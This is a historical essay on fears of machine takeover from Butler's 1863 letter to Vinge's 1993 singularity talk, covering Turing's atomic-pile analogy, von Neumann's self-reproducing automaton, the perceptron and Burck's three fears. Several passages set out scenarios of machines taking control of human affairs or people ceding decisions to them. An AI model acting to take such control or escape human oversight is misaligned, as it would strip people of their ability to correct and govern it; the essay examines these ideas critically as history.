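# Fears of machine takeover in early AI: emergence, the singularity and public anxiety, 1946–1993

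## Early computers and the fears they raised

Between the 1940s and the early 1990s, scientists, journalists, novelists and part of the public asked whether computers might take control of human affairs without anyone having planned it. ENIAC, the first programmable electronic computer, was unveiled to the public in 1946, and newspapers began calling such machines "giant brains". Nearly half a century later, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that technology would make superhuman intelligence possible within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after.

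People who took the idea seriously imagined it happening in different ways. Some imagined machines that would reproduce and evolve. Others thought that a computer with enough parts would start thinking unprompted, that a program able to learn would escape its builders' control, or that machines would design better machines until people could no longer understand them. Some critics expected people to stop making decisions because computers could decide faster, without any rebellion by the machines.

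### What a stored-program computer does

In 1950 the word "computer" could still mean a person. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) explained the new machines by comparing them to a clerk who calculates on paper and must follow a book of rules exactly. Each part of the clerk's work has a counterpart in the machine. The store holds information, as the paper does. The executive unit carries out single operations, such as adding two numbers, and the control keeps the operations in the right order.

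The machine is a stored-program computer because its book of rules is also kept in the store, written as numbers. Turing gave the example 6809430217. The last two digits, 17, stand for a kind of addition, and the other eight name two positions in the store. The machine adds the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and puts the result back in 4302. A program is a list of such instructions. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *Conjoined Twins*, a column in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, that the mathematician John von Neumann first described this arrangement in 1945, in his design for a computer named EDVAC. In another column for the magazine, *We Have Never Been Digital*, Haigh dates the first running of modern programs to 1948.

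To give such a machine a new job, an operator changes the numbers in its store, not the hardware. Turing pointed out that one digital computer with enough storage and speed can imitate any other machine that moves between distinct states, so nobody needs to build a new machine for each task. The owner of a power loom knows what it will do, but a computer's behavior depends on the contents of its store, which a running program can alter.

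### How a machine can change its own behaviour

The simplest way is the conditional branch, an instruction whose effect depends on what the machine finds. In one of Turing's examples, the machine goes to the instruction in position 6707 if position 4505 holds a zero, and otherwise carries on with the next instruction. He compared this to a mother who wants her son Tommy to call at the cobbler's every morning until her shoes are ready. She could ask him each day, or she could pin up one notice in the hall telling him to call every morning, however many mornings that takes, and to destroy the notice on the day he brings the shoes home.

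A program's behaviour can be very hard to foresee even when the program itself never changes. On the Manchester computer, which could store about 165,000 binary digits, or some 20 kilobytes, Turing ran a small program that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to predict from its replies how it would answer an untried number. Even quite short programs could surprise people, so surprise alone was not evidence of a mind.

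A machine can also store its experience and use it. Arthur Samuel, a researcher at IBM, taught a computer to play checkers in the late 1950s, and Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, explained the method to readers of the business magazine Fortune. The program looked ahead from the current position, considering each move together with the opponent's replies and its own counter-replies. It could not look at everything, since a game offers some 10<sup>40</sup> choices, so it had to estimate which positions were good. Samuel gave it two routines for improving. One kept a record of past positions and how they had turned out. The other revised the way the program appraised positions in general. The instructions for learning stayed as Samuel had written them, but the moves got better from game to game, until the machine consistently beat him. (Samuel denied that any of this would give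 a machine a will of its own.)

A third method keeps no explicit record. The Cornell psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the Perceptron in the late 1950s with military money. According to Haigh's *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, it had a crude 400-pixel camera, 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs. A weight is a setting that determines how strongly a signal passes along a connection. During training, the machine automatically strengthened some weights and weakened others so that its outputs fit the sample pictures better. Nobody wrote a rule for what makes a letter an A, so if the machine could tell an A from a B after training, the distinction was stored somewhere in the weights.

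Turing saw that talk of machines changing their own rules sounds like a contradiction, since the rules are supposed to describe completely how the machine will react to anything. He answered that a machine can have permanent rules that govern how it revises temporary ones, and he suggested the Constitution of the United States as a parallel. A learning machine therefore never breaks its program. But he also thought that its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the machine's behaviour to some extent. Much of the later argument about takeover was over how much weight to give each point, with people who feared it stressing the teacher's ignorance and others stressing the ability to predict.

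### From ENIAC to Vinge

The U.S. Army had commissioned ENIAC in 1943 for its ballistics laboratory. In 1949 Edmund Berkeley, a former insurance executive, published *Giant Brains: Or Machines That Think*, the first book on electronic computers for a general audience. Berkeley meant the title literally. He considered any device a mechanical brain if it handled information, moved it around internally and flexibly controlled the order of its own operations. He told readers how to build one at home from relays, two light bulbs and a pair of paper-tape readers. He also asked what he would do when a robot machine made all his skills worthless.

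The name "artificial intelligence" dates from 1955, when McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, asked for funds to bring ten men to Dartmouth College for two months in the summer of 1956. They started from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. Their seven topics included networks of artificial neurons and "self-improvement", which they expected any truly intelligent machine to carry out. They listed self-improvement as a problem worth studying and expressed no worry about it. Haigh reads the Dartmouth programme as a retreat from Berkeley's view that every computer was already thinking. The new field reserved the word for things that were hard to program, such as learning, using language and forming concepts.

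The retreat did not lower the forecasts. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said that in much less than 25 years it would be technically possible to replace people with machines in every function in an organisation. Progress was slower than forecast. American funding for machine translation largely ended after a critical official report in 1966. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a single layer of weights, as in the Perceptron, could recognise only a limited range of patterns. Most AI researchers then turned to programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill, reporting to a British research council, opposed funding for the more ambitious work on machine intelligence.

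Popular accounts often describe the years after Lighthill's report as a first "AI winter". Haigh disputes this in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM. Although the field had disappointed its sponsors, it kept growing, and the main American interest group for AI went from 1,241 members when the report came out to 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Membership only measures interest, though, so the field may still have failed to deliver what Simon promised.

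In the 1980s, companies and governments invested heavily in expert systems, programs built on rules that engineers compiled by interviewing human specialists. The boom had collapsed by the end of the decade, as Haigh recounts in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM. Meanwhile, neural networks came back, largely outside the leading AI laboratories. Networks with several layers had been difficult to train because many paths join an input to an output, which made it unclear how to adjust the weights. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a method for doing this, back-propagation, in *Nature*. When Vinge gave his talk in March 1993, neural networks were still a promising minority interest, and the expert-systems industry had just failed. He based his forecast mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and said he would be surprised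 if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

### Burck's three fears

Burck's October 1964 article contains the most useful classification of worries about computers by any journalist of the time. He thought three fears covered nearly all of them.

The first fear was that computers would destroy so many jobs that the economy could not cope. Burck blamed "offbeat groups" for the noise about this and thought the fear was wrong, because he expected computers to keep the American economy growing. The second fear was that computers would become so intelligent, even creative, that most people would sink to a humiliating and inferior place in the world. The third was that the machine's "neat, clean decisions" would tempt people to give up decisions they ought to make themselves, including moral and social ones. This report uses "deference" to mean the habit of accepting a machine's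 judgement in place of one's own.

What follows covers only the second and third fears, in which people stand to lose the power to make decisions. Mass unemployment would be a disaster, but people would still have to manage it. In the version Burck reports, the government has to step in on a massive scale, so it still makes the decisions.

Burck believed that the third fear would not matter if the second came true. If computers ever exceeded human brainpower, "broadly defined", he reasoned, their judgements would also be better, and people would have no reason to regret following them. If brainpower includes good judgement on moral questions, this claim is true more or less by definition. If it means skill at solving problems, the claim looks doubtful, because a machine could be far better than people at reaching a goal without being any better at choosing one. Burck's own article supports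 this doubt by quoting the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who argued that a computer pursues its assigned problem single-mindedly, while human thought serves many motives at once. Neisser considered this defect harmless in technical work but extremely important once people use computers for military, moral and government decisions.

Machines could also outrank people without ruling them, just as a chess champion outranks nearly everyone at chess but has no authority over them. The second fear would end in machines running things only if they acted on their own initiative or people handed them the authority, and the latter is Burck's third fear.

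Burck notes that in 1964 no chess program could yet play much better than an advanced novice. He explains that the second fear rested on what research might achieve and on three modest facts about existing machines: a computer could learn "after a fashion", it could show purposeful behaviour of a narrow kind, and it sometimes did things its programmer had not expected. He was not much alarmed, and he was writing for businessmen who were buying the machines. He does not say how many people held each fear, so his list is evidence only of which worries were in circulation.

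### The main terms

Takeover here means that machines come to control human affairs, either by their own action or because people stop deciding. A machine is autonomous if it pursues courses of action that nobody specified and nobody can readily control. Turing's number program was unpredictable, but it was not autonomous because it didn't pursue anything. Samuel's checkers player chose moves that nobody had specified, but it wasn't autonomous either, because it only played checkers and Samuel could stop it at any time. Takeover does not require autonomy, since even a fully obedient computer could end up settling every important question in a country if the people in charge got used to asking it.

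The subject here is machines that become dominant without their builders intending it. People built nearly all of these machines on purpose, but for some ordinary job. A machine built to dominate, say by a dictator who wants an incorruptible governor for his subjects, would be a familiar political danger using new technology. Burck reports an example of unplanned dominance from David Johnson, of the University of Washington, and the psychologist Arthur Kobler. Military computers might react so fast that the officers who nominally make the judgements would have no time to make them, even though nobody had decided to remove the officers. Vinge thought the decisive event would probably surprise even the researchers involved. He imagined them protesting that all their earlier models had been catatonic and that they had only been adjusting some parameters.

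Emergence is behaviour of a whole system that arises from the interactions of its parts and is not evident in any one of them. In the Perceptron, any recognition of a letter comes from the weights together, not from a single weight. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity is undefined or infinite. The fraction 1/x has one at x = 0, and it grows without limit as x shrinks towards 0. By extension, the word came to mean a time beyond which nobody can foresee human affairs, or in Vinge's phrase "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

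The terms "emergence" and "singularity" are convenient but can be anachronistic when applied to early computers. Researchers were arguing about emergence in AI in the 1980s. "Singularity" appears in a recollection of von Neumann's conversation from the 1950s and later reached a wider public mainly through Vinge, whose *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* gives a magazine piece of January 1983 as his first attempt at the idea in print. The public of the 1950s used neither word about computers, speaking instead of giant brains, robots and thinking machines. Even Burck, who wrote at length in 1964 about machines that might outwit their makers, used neither term. He reported that many researchers shuddered at the phrase "artificial intelligence" because it made people emotional.

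## Machines that reproduce and evolve

People were worrying about machines as a rival species more than eighty years before ENIAC, because they had applied Charles Darwin's theory of natural selection to machinery. The theory requires individuals that vary, offspring that inherit the variations, and conditions in which some variants leave more offspring than others. Some of Darwin's first readers noticed that individuals need not be made of flesh to meet these requirements.

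### Butler's argument

Samuel Butler, an Englishman in his twenties, read *On the Origin of Species* while working in New Zealand. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter in a history of self-reproducing machines, he wrote an anonymous dialogue about Darwin's theory for The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, in late 1862. He followed it on 13 June 1863 with *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the same paper signed "Cellarius".

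Butler began by tracing all machinery back to the lever, and pointed to the engines of the steamship Great Eastern to show how much faster machines had developed than animals or plants. He compared the useless leftover parts of some machines to the rudimentary organs of animals. The pocket watch, he wrote, had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction.

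Evolution also requires selection. In Butler's account, people select machines by keeping and copying the ones that serve them best, so "subservience to the use of man" does for machines what natural selection does for animals. He thought people were using this power to make machines ever more self-regulating, and he expected self-regulation to become for machines what intellect had been for humanity.

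Butler thought people and machines would at first depend on each other. If Britain lost all its animals at once and couldn't replace them through foreign trade, he argued, many people would die. Machines without people would be at least as badly off, since they need people to build, fuel and mend them. He therefore expected machines to treat people kindly, much as people treat horses and dogs. But every day more people spent their working lives tending or improving machines, and he thought it only a matter of time before machines held "the real supremacy over the world". He called for war to the death against every machine, adding that if readers thought this impossible, their servitude had already begun.

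That last step is the weakest, because people can depend on something without being governed by it. Giving up wheat, for example, would also cause mass starvation. Butler's better point is that a society can lose the option of turning back even while each of its members stays free to choose. Each purchase of a better machine is sensible on its own, but nobody decides how many machines the society should adopt overall. This falls short of takeover because people still make the individual decisions, but they have lost the important choice of whether to turn back.

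Butler expanded the letter for a London paper in 1865 and again for a novel about an imaginary country. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) describes the changes. One objection to the letter was that steam engines don't give birth to steam engines. In the novel, Butler replied that many plants need bees to reproduce, and that only some members of an ant colony breed. He argued that machines likewise reproduce as a group, since nearly every machine is made by other machines. He also made the market the driving force of machine evolution. Because people profit from making machines "breed better and better", the machines live like parasites on human greed. He feared that human bodies would waste away for lack of selection, because machines let the weak do as much as the strong.

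### Does the argument need conscious machines?

In the letter to The Press, Butler gave his future machines calm minds, free of envy and guilt. Most of his forecast does not depend on this, because selection by usefulness works on things without minds, as any plant breeder knows, and people can end up as the attendants of an unconscious machine. Only the more comfortable part, the machines' "beneficent rule", requires minds, since machines can treat people kindly only if they have something like aims of their own.

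Butler did defend the possibility of machine consciousness in the novel. *The Book of the Machines*, a treatise that takes up three of its chapters, opens by imagining an observer of the young Earth, then a hot ball with a cooling crust. If he knew no science, he would have denied that anything conscious could come from such a cinder. The analogy is a good answer to the claim that machines can never be conscious because they aren't conscious now, but it gives no reason to think that they will be, since most cinders stay lifeless.

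It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant any of this. Reviewers took the machine chapters of *Erewhon* as a joke against Darwin, which Butler denied in the preface to the second edition (1872). He said he greatly admired Darwin and hinted that his real target was another book, which he would not name. He also called the chapters an example of "the specious misuse of analogy". In 1865 he had argued the other side in a second article for the Christchurch paper, treating machines as extensions of the human body that could improve the species. He wrote in 1901 that this second view had led him to a theory of life he still thought sound. Butler therefore invented the argument, but his writing is poor evidence that anyone in the 1860s was frightened of machines.

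### From Butler to the computer

In about 1867, Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, described to a Cambridge discussion club a robot whose brain was a set of wheels connected by bands. When two wheels turned at the same moment, the band between them tightened, and so the machine learned to associate one thing with another. Marshall added that the robot might build others like itself, with small accidental differences, and that those best at finding fuel would run longest. His machines would evolve by natural selection, whereas Butler's evolve because customers choose among them. But as Taylor and Dorin note, Marshall's paper was not published until 1994, so it cannot have spread the idea.

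Novelists spread the idea, but they disagreed about which human abilities a machine would have to acquire. In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live underground and a worldwide Machine meets all their bodily needs. The Machine repairs itself with a "mending apparatus" until that apparatus breaks down and the society collapses. Forster acknowledged Butler's influence, but the people in his story are helpless because the Machine has worked so well for so long, not because it has ambitions of its own.

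Other writers made the robots' long-term survival depend on whether they could reproduce. The robots of Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) overpower their makers but cannot make more robots without a secret formula. In Joseph Kelleam's *Rust* (1939), robots that have outlived humanity try and fail to build successors before they corrode.

S. Fowler Wright, in *Automata* (1929), and John W. Campbell, in *The Last Evolution* (1932), went beyond reproduction to machines that design their own offspring. Design is faster than natural selection because it can aim for improvements instead of waiting for lucky accidents, and Campbell imagined evolution leaping ahead overnight. Philip K. Dick used the same idea in *Second Variety* (1953), where an army builds killer robots so dangerous that it has to leave them to manufacture themselves, and new, more human-looking types begin to appear.

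The crystallographer J. D. Bernal imagined people and machines evolving together. In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929) he described hollow globes in space, about ten miles across, each with twenty or thirty thousand inhabitants. The globes would build more globes, grow different from one another and compete for sunlight and asteroid rock. Their inhabitants would gradually replace parts of their bodies with artificial ones. Bernal saw this as the next stage of human evolution, and he expected people to let artificial life evolve freely only in experiments. Laurence Manning portrayed a similar partnership less hopefully in a 1933 story. Its alien robots are amused to learn that people think themselves the masters of their machines, because people are the ones who feed, tend and improve them.

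Taylor and Dorin found that most of these writers thought the evolution of machines was inevitable. Only Čapek gave much thought to whether people might control how machines reproduce. This gap is surprising, because a breeder who dislikes how a breed is developing can stop breeding it. Butler and Bernal saw almost no remedy except giving up technology altogether. Taylor and Dorin searched mainly in English and warn that the works they found may lean towards the dystopian, so their history can show which ideas were available but not how many people held them.

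### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

All these writers assumed that a machine could build another as good as itself. John von Neumann examined a plausible reason to doubt this in a lecture at a symposium on the brain in September 1948.

Living things reproduce without getting simpler, and over long periods of evolution some lineages have become more complex. But a machine that builds another machine seems to need a complete description of it, together with some apparatus for reading the description and carrying it out. That would make the builder more complicated than the machine it builds, and each generation would be simpler than the last. Ordinary manufacturing fits this pattern. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) points out that making a machine takes a more complicated machine, and making the most complicated ones takes people.

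Von Neumann (1951), in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, resolved the conflict by designing a machine on paper. He imagined large numbers of simple parts floating in a reservoir. About a dozen kinds of part would be enough. He asked whether someone could assemble these parts into a machine that would then build copies of itself from the parts around it. According to *Fundamental Principles in Bacterial Physiology* (2017), he wanted his definition of self-reproduction to exclude trivial cases such as the growth of a crystal, which also makes more of itself.

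His machine has four components:

- A constructor, A. Given a description of any machine, it builds that machine from the floating parts.
- A copier, B. Given any description, it makes a duplicate, as a device might read one punched tape and punch another just like it.
- A controller, C, which makes the other two work in the right order.
- A stored description, I, itself a chain of parts that serves the purpose of a tape.

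The constructor adapts Turing's universal machine, which can imitate any other computer when given a description of that computer. Von Neumann wanted a machine that produced other machines instead of marks on a tape, and he saw no difficulty in principle with this change.

Call the first three components together D, so that D = A + B + C, and write I<sub>X</sub> for the description of some machine X. When D receives I<sub>X</sub>, the controller first has the constructor build X. Then it has the copier duplicate I<sub>X</sub>, puts the duplicate inside the new machine and releases the result. In short:

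D + I<sub>X</sub> produces X + I<sub>X</sub>

X can be any machine that the constructor is able to build, and D is one of them. Putting D in place of X gives:

D + I<sub>D</sub> produces D + I<sub>D</sub>

The machine on the left, which von Neumann called E, has made another E.

Von Neumann avoided an infinite regress by letting I<sub>D</sub> describe only D, including the slot for a description but not the description that fills it. A full description of E would have to include a description of E's description, and so on for ever. The constructor follows I<sub>D</sub> as a set of instructions, while the copier duplicates it without interpreting it, just as a printer can reprint a recipe in a language he cannot read. This isn't circular, because D is complete before anyone writes I<sub>D</sub>, and inserting I<sub>D</sub> doesn't alter D.

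A small addition makes the machine capable of inherited change. Let the stored description cover D and also some other device F, so that each machine reproduces itself and makes an F as well. An accidental change in the part that describes D will usually leave the offspring unable to reproduce. An accident in the part that describes F does no such harm. The offspring still reproduce, but from then on they make a slightly different device, F′, and pass the change on. Von Neumann compared the description to a gene and the accident to a mutation. (He added that a real gene probably holds only general cues, not a complete plan.)

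*From Idea to Reality*, another chapter of the history by Taylor and Dorin, describes von Neumann as seeking machines that could do useful work besides reproducing, with the work becoming more complex as the machines evolved. *Artificial life* (2021) gives the distinctions that Taylor and Dorin later drew between kinds of replicator. Standard replicators only copy themselves, evolvable replicators can also change by natural selection, and manufacturing replicators make other goods as they multiply. Von Neumann's machine with the extra device F makes other goods and can in principle evolve.

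### The complexity threshold

Von Neumann drew a general conclusion from this design. At low levels of complication, he thought, machines can probably make only machines simpler than themselves. Above some minimum level they can make their equals, or even their superiors. (This threshold concerns building, unlike the critical size at which Turing suggested a machine might begin to have ideas.)

The old argument fails above the threshold because a constructor can receive the plan of what it builds from outside, rather than having to contain it. A fixed constructor can therefore build something bigger and more complicated than itself if the instructions are long enough. Von Neumann saw nothing mysterious in this, since the extra complication comes from the instructions.

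But somebody or something has to supply the better instructions, because E on its own only makes copies of itself. Its descendants will become more complex only if accidents improve their descriptions and the improved machines then do better than the rest. Von Neumann had shown that this was logically possible, but not that it would happen.

His two claims about the threshold are not equally well supported. The design of E is strong evidence that machines above the line are possible, but the claim about machines below it is a plausible generalisation, which is why he said "probably". He gave no figure for where the line falls, and admitted that nobody had ever clearly defined "complication". His design doesn't mark the minimum either. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes a critic who calls the ability to construct any machine "absurdly overkill" if the aim is only self-replication.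 The critic also argues that a so-called universal constructor can't necessarily construct itself. In a later version of the theory, von Neumann avoided this problem by considering only machines that are inactive at the start.

### What the theory leaves out

Von Neumann's result removes one logical objection to self-reproducing machines, but only by assuming away most of the practical ones.

The largest assumption is the reservoir, which supplies finished parts in great numbers, so the machine never has to mine ore, refine metal or make a component. In the discussion after the lecture, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch asked whether computers could replace their own parts after damage in an air raid. Von Neumann answered that machines could certainly repair themselves under suitable conditions, but that living tissue tends to restore itself when injured, while industrial materials hardly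 do. He attributed this to the imperfect technology of the day. According to Taylor and Dorin, seventy years later nobody had yet built the large mechanical self-reproducers that the early authors imagined.

The machines in the outline also never have to find fuel, whereas in Marshall's scheme the search for fuel caused selection. While parts are plentiful, no variant has an advantage, so the machines can mutate without evolving in any direction. Selection would begin once parts or energy ran short.

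Engineers might also prevent evolution by building machines that copy themselves almost perfectly, which would leave selection almost no variation to act on. In the same discussion, von Neumann considered a computer that makes one error in every 10<sup>10</sup> operations. On a problem of 10<sup>12</sup> operations, it would make about a hundred errors and be useless. If three such computers compare results after every operation and go with the majority, the chance that two are wrong together somewhere in the problem falls to about one in 33 million. He was talking about calculation, but builders could protect a machine's stored description in much the same way.

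The missing motive matters less than it seems to, because evolution doesn't require anything to want to survive. Whatever copies itself most successfully becomes common. But a population can become common without taking control, as bacteria have. For a population of machines to dominate human affairs, it would have to compete with people for something they need, or people would have to depend on it.

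Butler's argument was about dependence and did not require machines that could reproduce by themselves. He thought the day when machines could do so was "very remote", and expected people to become their servants in the meantime because machines would still need people. Von Neumann showed that self-reproducing machines were logically possible, but he gave no new reason to think that people would become servants.

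### Turing and *Erewhon*

Turing applied Butler's ending to computers. In *Can digital computers think?*, a talk on the BBC's Third Programme on 15 May 1951, he said that if a machine could think, it might think more intelligently than people do. Even if people kept machines subservient, say by switching off the power at strategic moments, they would feel greatly humbled as a species. He compared this to the danger of being overtaken by the pig or the rat, which is possible in theory but worries nobody because these animals have lived alongside people for so long without getting much cleverer. He thought the danger from machines was much closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

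In another talk from about the same time, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", he asked his listeners to assume that intelligent machines were possible. Once machine thinking had started, he said, it would probably soon leave human thinking behind. People should therefore expect machines "to take control" eventually, as in *Erewhon*. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, later dismissed such passages as comic-strip stuff. Turing enjoyed teasing his audience, but he raised the prospect in both talks, and in the first he said it could fairly cause anxiety.

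Butler's account depended on many generations of machines, each a little more useful than the last. Turing reached the same ending with machines that only had to think and go on learning. The machines in his talk do not breed, and customers do not select them. They get ahead because they don't die and can sharpen their wits by talking to each other.

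## Machines large enough to start thinking by themselves

In his talks, Turing assumed that a machine could start to think. A year earlier, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he had suggested how this might happen by comparing a mind to an atomic pile, as nuclear reactors were then called. The comparison can easily be read as a simple theory about size, in which a machine begins to have ideas of its own once enough parts are connected.

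### The atomic pile

Turing was answering Ada Lovelace, who had written in the 1840s that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could do only what people knew how to order it to do. He granted that a person might put an idea into a machine and get a limited response before the machine fell quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. He also compared the machine to a small atomic pile, in which a neutron entering from outside causes a disturbance that dies away. In a large enough pile, the disturbance keeps growing until it destroys the pile.

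Turing gave no figures, but the arithmetic of chain reactions is easy to apply. Let k be the average number of further ideas that each idea sets off directly. One idea from outside leads to k more, those lead to k<sup>2</sup>, and so on. If k is less than 1, the total, counting the first idea, is

1 + k + k<sup>2</sup> + k<sup>3</sup> + … = 1/(1 − k)

The total is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. At k = 1 it has no limit. Above 1, each round is on average bigger than the last, so with k at 1.1 the fiftieth round alone would average about 117 ideas, though a particular chain can still die out by chance. The analogy is appealing because it explains how a machine could stay dull through years of improvement and then change abruptly, without any great change in its parts.

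Turing's own claims were modest. He thought most human minds were "subcritical", meaning that an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. A small proportion were supercritical and might answer an idea with a whole theory. Animals' minds seemed to him clearly subcritical. He asked whether anyone could make a supercritical machine, but left the question open. He called the analogy one of his "recitations tending to produce belief" rather than a convincing argument.

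Neutrons escape through the surface of a real pile. A bigger pile has less surface for its volume, so a smaller share of them escapes and k rises. Turing named nothing in a mind that corresponds to the surface, and his examples fit a theory about size rather badly. He put people on both sides of the line, though human brains differ little in size, and elephants fall below it, though their brains are bigger than human brains.

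He also thought the main obstacle was programming rather than size. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity ran from 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> binary digits. He favoured the lower figures, and said he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10<sup>9</sup> to pass for a person in a typed conversation, at least with a blind man.

Two claims are easy to confuse. The first is that a suitably organised machine will think only if it has enough parts, which is compatible with everything Turing wrote. The second is much stronger: enough connected parts will think however they are arranged. Stories about networks that start thinking by themselves depend on the second claim, and so does the fear that somebody might build a thinking machine by accident.

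Even a supercritical machine need not be autonomous. It could answer every question with a brilliant theory and then wait for the next one.

The British philosopher John Lucas replied to the analogy in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961). He conceded that complexity often brings differences in kind, and that a complicated enough machine might stop being predictable even in principle and "begin to have a mind of its own". But he said it would then no longer be a machine, because a machine is something whose behaviour we can understand from the operations of its parts. He compared its builders to parents, who also create minds.

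Lucas's reply depends on how he defines a machine, and his concession matters more to anyone worried about takeover. Refusing to call an unpredictable artificial mind a machine would not make people any safer from it. In the rest of his paper, Lucas argues from Gödel's theorem that no machine can fully match a human mind. Philosophers have made numerous objections to this conclusion, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*. Even if he was right, the argument would not show that large assemblies of parts stay under control.

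### Self-organising systems and the perceptron

If thinking depends on very large numbers of connections, nobody will probably set them all by hand. Researchers in the 1950s and 1960s therefore became interested in self-organising systems, machines whose internal connections change through experience. The best-known was Rosenblatt's perceptron. On the Seawall's *Frank Rosenblatt in Passing* recounts that when Rosenblatt had to defend calling it a mechanical brain, he told The New Yorker that it was "a self-organizing system" and that any brain is precisely that.

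Rosenblatt used "perceptron" for a whole family of networks, of which the machine he built was one. The simplest, as described by Rosenblatt (1962), in *Principles of Neurodynamics*, has three layers:

- Sensory units, which respond to light at points on an artificial retina.
- Association units, each connected to a number of sensory units, typically at random. Some connections count for the unit and others against it, and the unit switches on if the total reaches a threshold.
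- A response unit, which adds up the weights of the connections from all the association units that are on. It answers +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if the sum is negative.

In this simplest design, the wiring between the first two layers never changes, and learning adjusts only the weights between the association units and the response unit. In a 1958 article on the theory, Rosenblatt proposed that a brain stores information as new connections, so that a later stimulus automatically uses the pathways that earlier ones created and the brain doesn't need to look anything up.

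The correction rule changes nothing if the answer is right. If the answer should have been +1 and wasn't, the rule adds a fixed amount to the weight of every association unit that was on. If the answer should have been −1 and wasn't, it subtracts the same amount from those weights.

Suppose a perceptron with five association units has to answer +1 to a square on the left and −1 to a square on the right. The left square switches on units 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the right square switches on units 3, 4 and 5. The weights start at 0, 1, −1, −1 and 1, and each correction changes a weight by 1.

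| Stage | Weights of units 1 to 5 | Sum for left square | Sum for right square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 1, −1, −1, 1 | −1 (wrong) | −1 (right) |
| After correcting the left square | 1, 2, 0, 0, 1 | 3 (right) | 1 (wrong) |
| After correcting the right square | 1, 2, −1, −1, 0 | 1 (right) | −2 (right) |

The first correction fixes the answer for the left square but makes the answer for the right one wrong, because the squares share two units. The second correction fixes the answer for the right square. Rosenblatt proved that if any set of weights gives the right answer to every picture, the procedure will reach such a set after finitely many corrections, provided that every picture keeps being shown.

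A perceptron is closer to a self-organising machine than a hand-written program is, although a person still has to identify its errors.

### What the Navy expected

The Office of Naval Research paid for the work, and the public first heard of it in July 1958. Under the headline "New Navy Device Learns By Doing", the New York Times reported that the Navy had revealed the embryo of a computer that it expected would be able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

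The demonstration was a simulation on an IBM 704, a large general-purpose computer. It received cards with squares marked on either the left or the right, and after fifty trials it began to tell the two kinds apart.

The newspaper was reporting a forecast by the Navy, and the word "embryo" made clear that the machine could not yet do these things. But little in the design supported the forecast. A perceptron has no mechanism for building anything, whereas von Neumann's self-reproducing machine needed a constructor and a copier. On consciousness, Rosenblatt wrote in his 1962 book that experiments on a "self concept" were too remote from the abilities of present perceptrons to need further consideration.

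He blamed much of the scientific hostility to his work on the press, which he said had handled the announcement like "a pack of happy bloodhounds". One Oklahoma headline read "Frankenstein Monster Designed by Navy Robot That Thinks". The New York Times returned to the subject on 13 July with "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*.

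But the reporters did not have to invent much. That summer Rosenblatt (1958) told readers of *Research Trends*, the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory's magazine, that they were "about to witness the birth" of a machine with human qualities. It would perceive, recognise and identify its surroundings "without any human training or control".

Rosenblatt's own later results contradict that last phrase, at least for the simple perceptron. In his book, he lists excessive dependence on outside evaluation as one of five main defects of three-layer perceptrons. When nobody marked the answers and such a network strengthened whatever response it gave, it settled into a useful classification only in exceptional conditions. Networks with a fourth layer, or with connections among the association units, could do better in theory, but only if the pictures persisted and moved gradually, as real objects do.

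By then Rosenblatt was presenting the perceptron as a model of the brain, useful for finding the physical conditions for the "emergence" of psychological properties. He meant properties that a mathematician could derive from the wiring and the learning rule, or find by simulation, which is very different from a machine starting to think by itself because it has grown large.

### The price of a brain

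The cost of so many parts was an obvious objection to building a giant artificial brain. Burck cited an estimate, without naming its source, that duplicating all the brain's cells and connections would cost more than $1 quintillion, even at the "ludicrously low" price of 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection.

The $1 quintillion estimate does not fit the other numbers in the same article. Burck gave the brain 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each. The cells would cost $500 million and the trillion connections $10 billion, for a total of $10.5 billion, so the published figure is about 100 million times too high. Even with 10,000 connections per cell, Burck's upper figure, the total would be about $1 trillion. It would reach $1 quintillion only if every cell were connected to every other cell, which is not true of any brain.

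The corrected figure was still enormous for 1964, and the prices were imaginary. Rosenblatt's machine used motor-driven devices for its weights and a large plugboard for its wiring, and he called both "intolerable solutions for very large systems". Cost was therefore a good reason not to expect an artificial brain soon, but prices fall, and cost did not determine what such a machine would do if someone built it. Burck also noted that some of the brain's functions could probably be reproduced with far fewer cells.

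Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program, had a better objection, that nobody knew how the brain's cells connect. He considered building a reasonable copy of the brain about as likely as every American having a coronary on the same night. He accepted that a machine as complex as the brain might in theory act independently of people. But he expected the odds to improve only as people came to understand thinking, and he thought their ability to control the machine would improve too.

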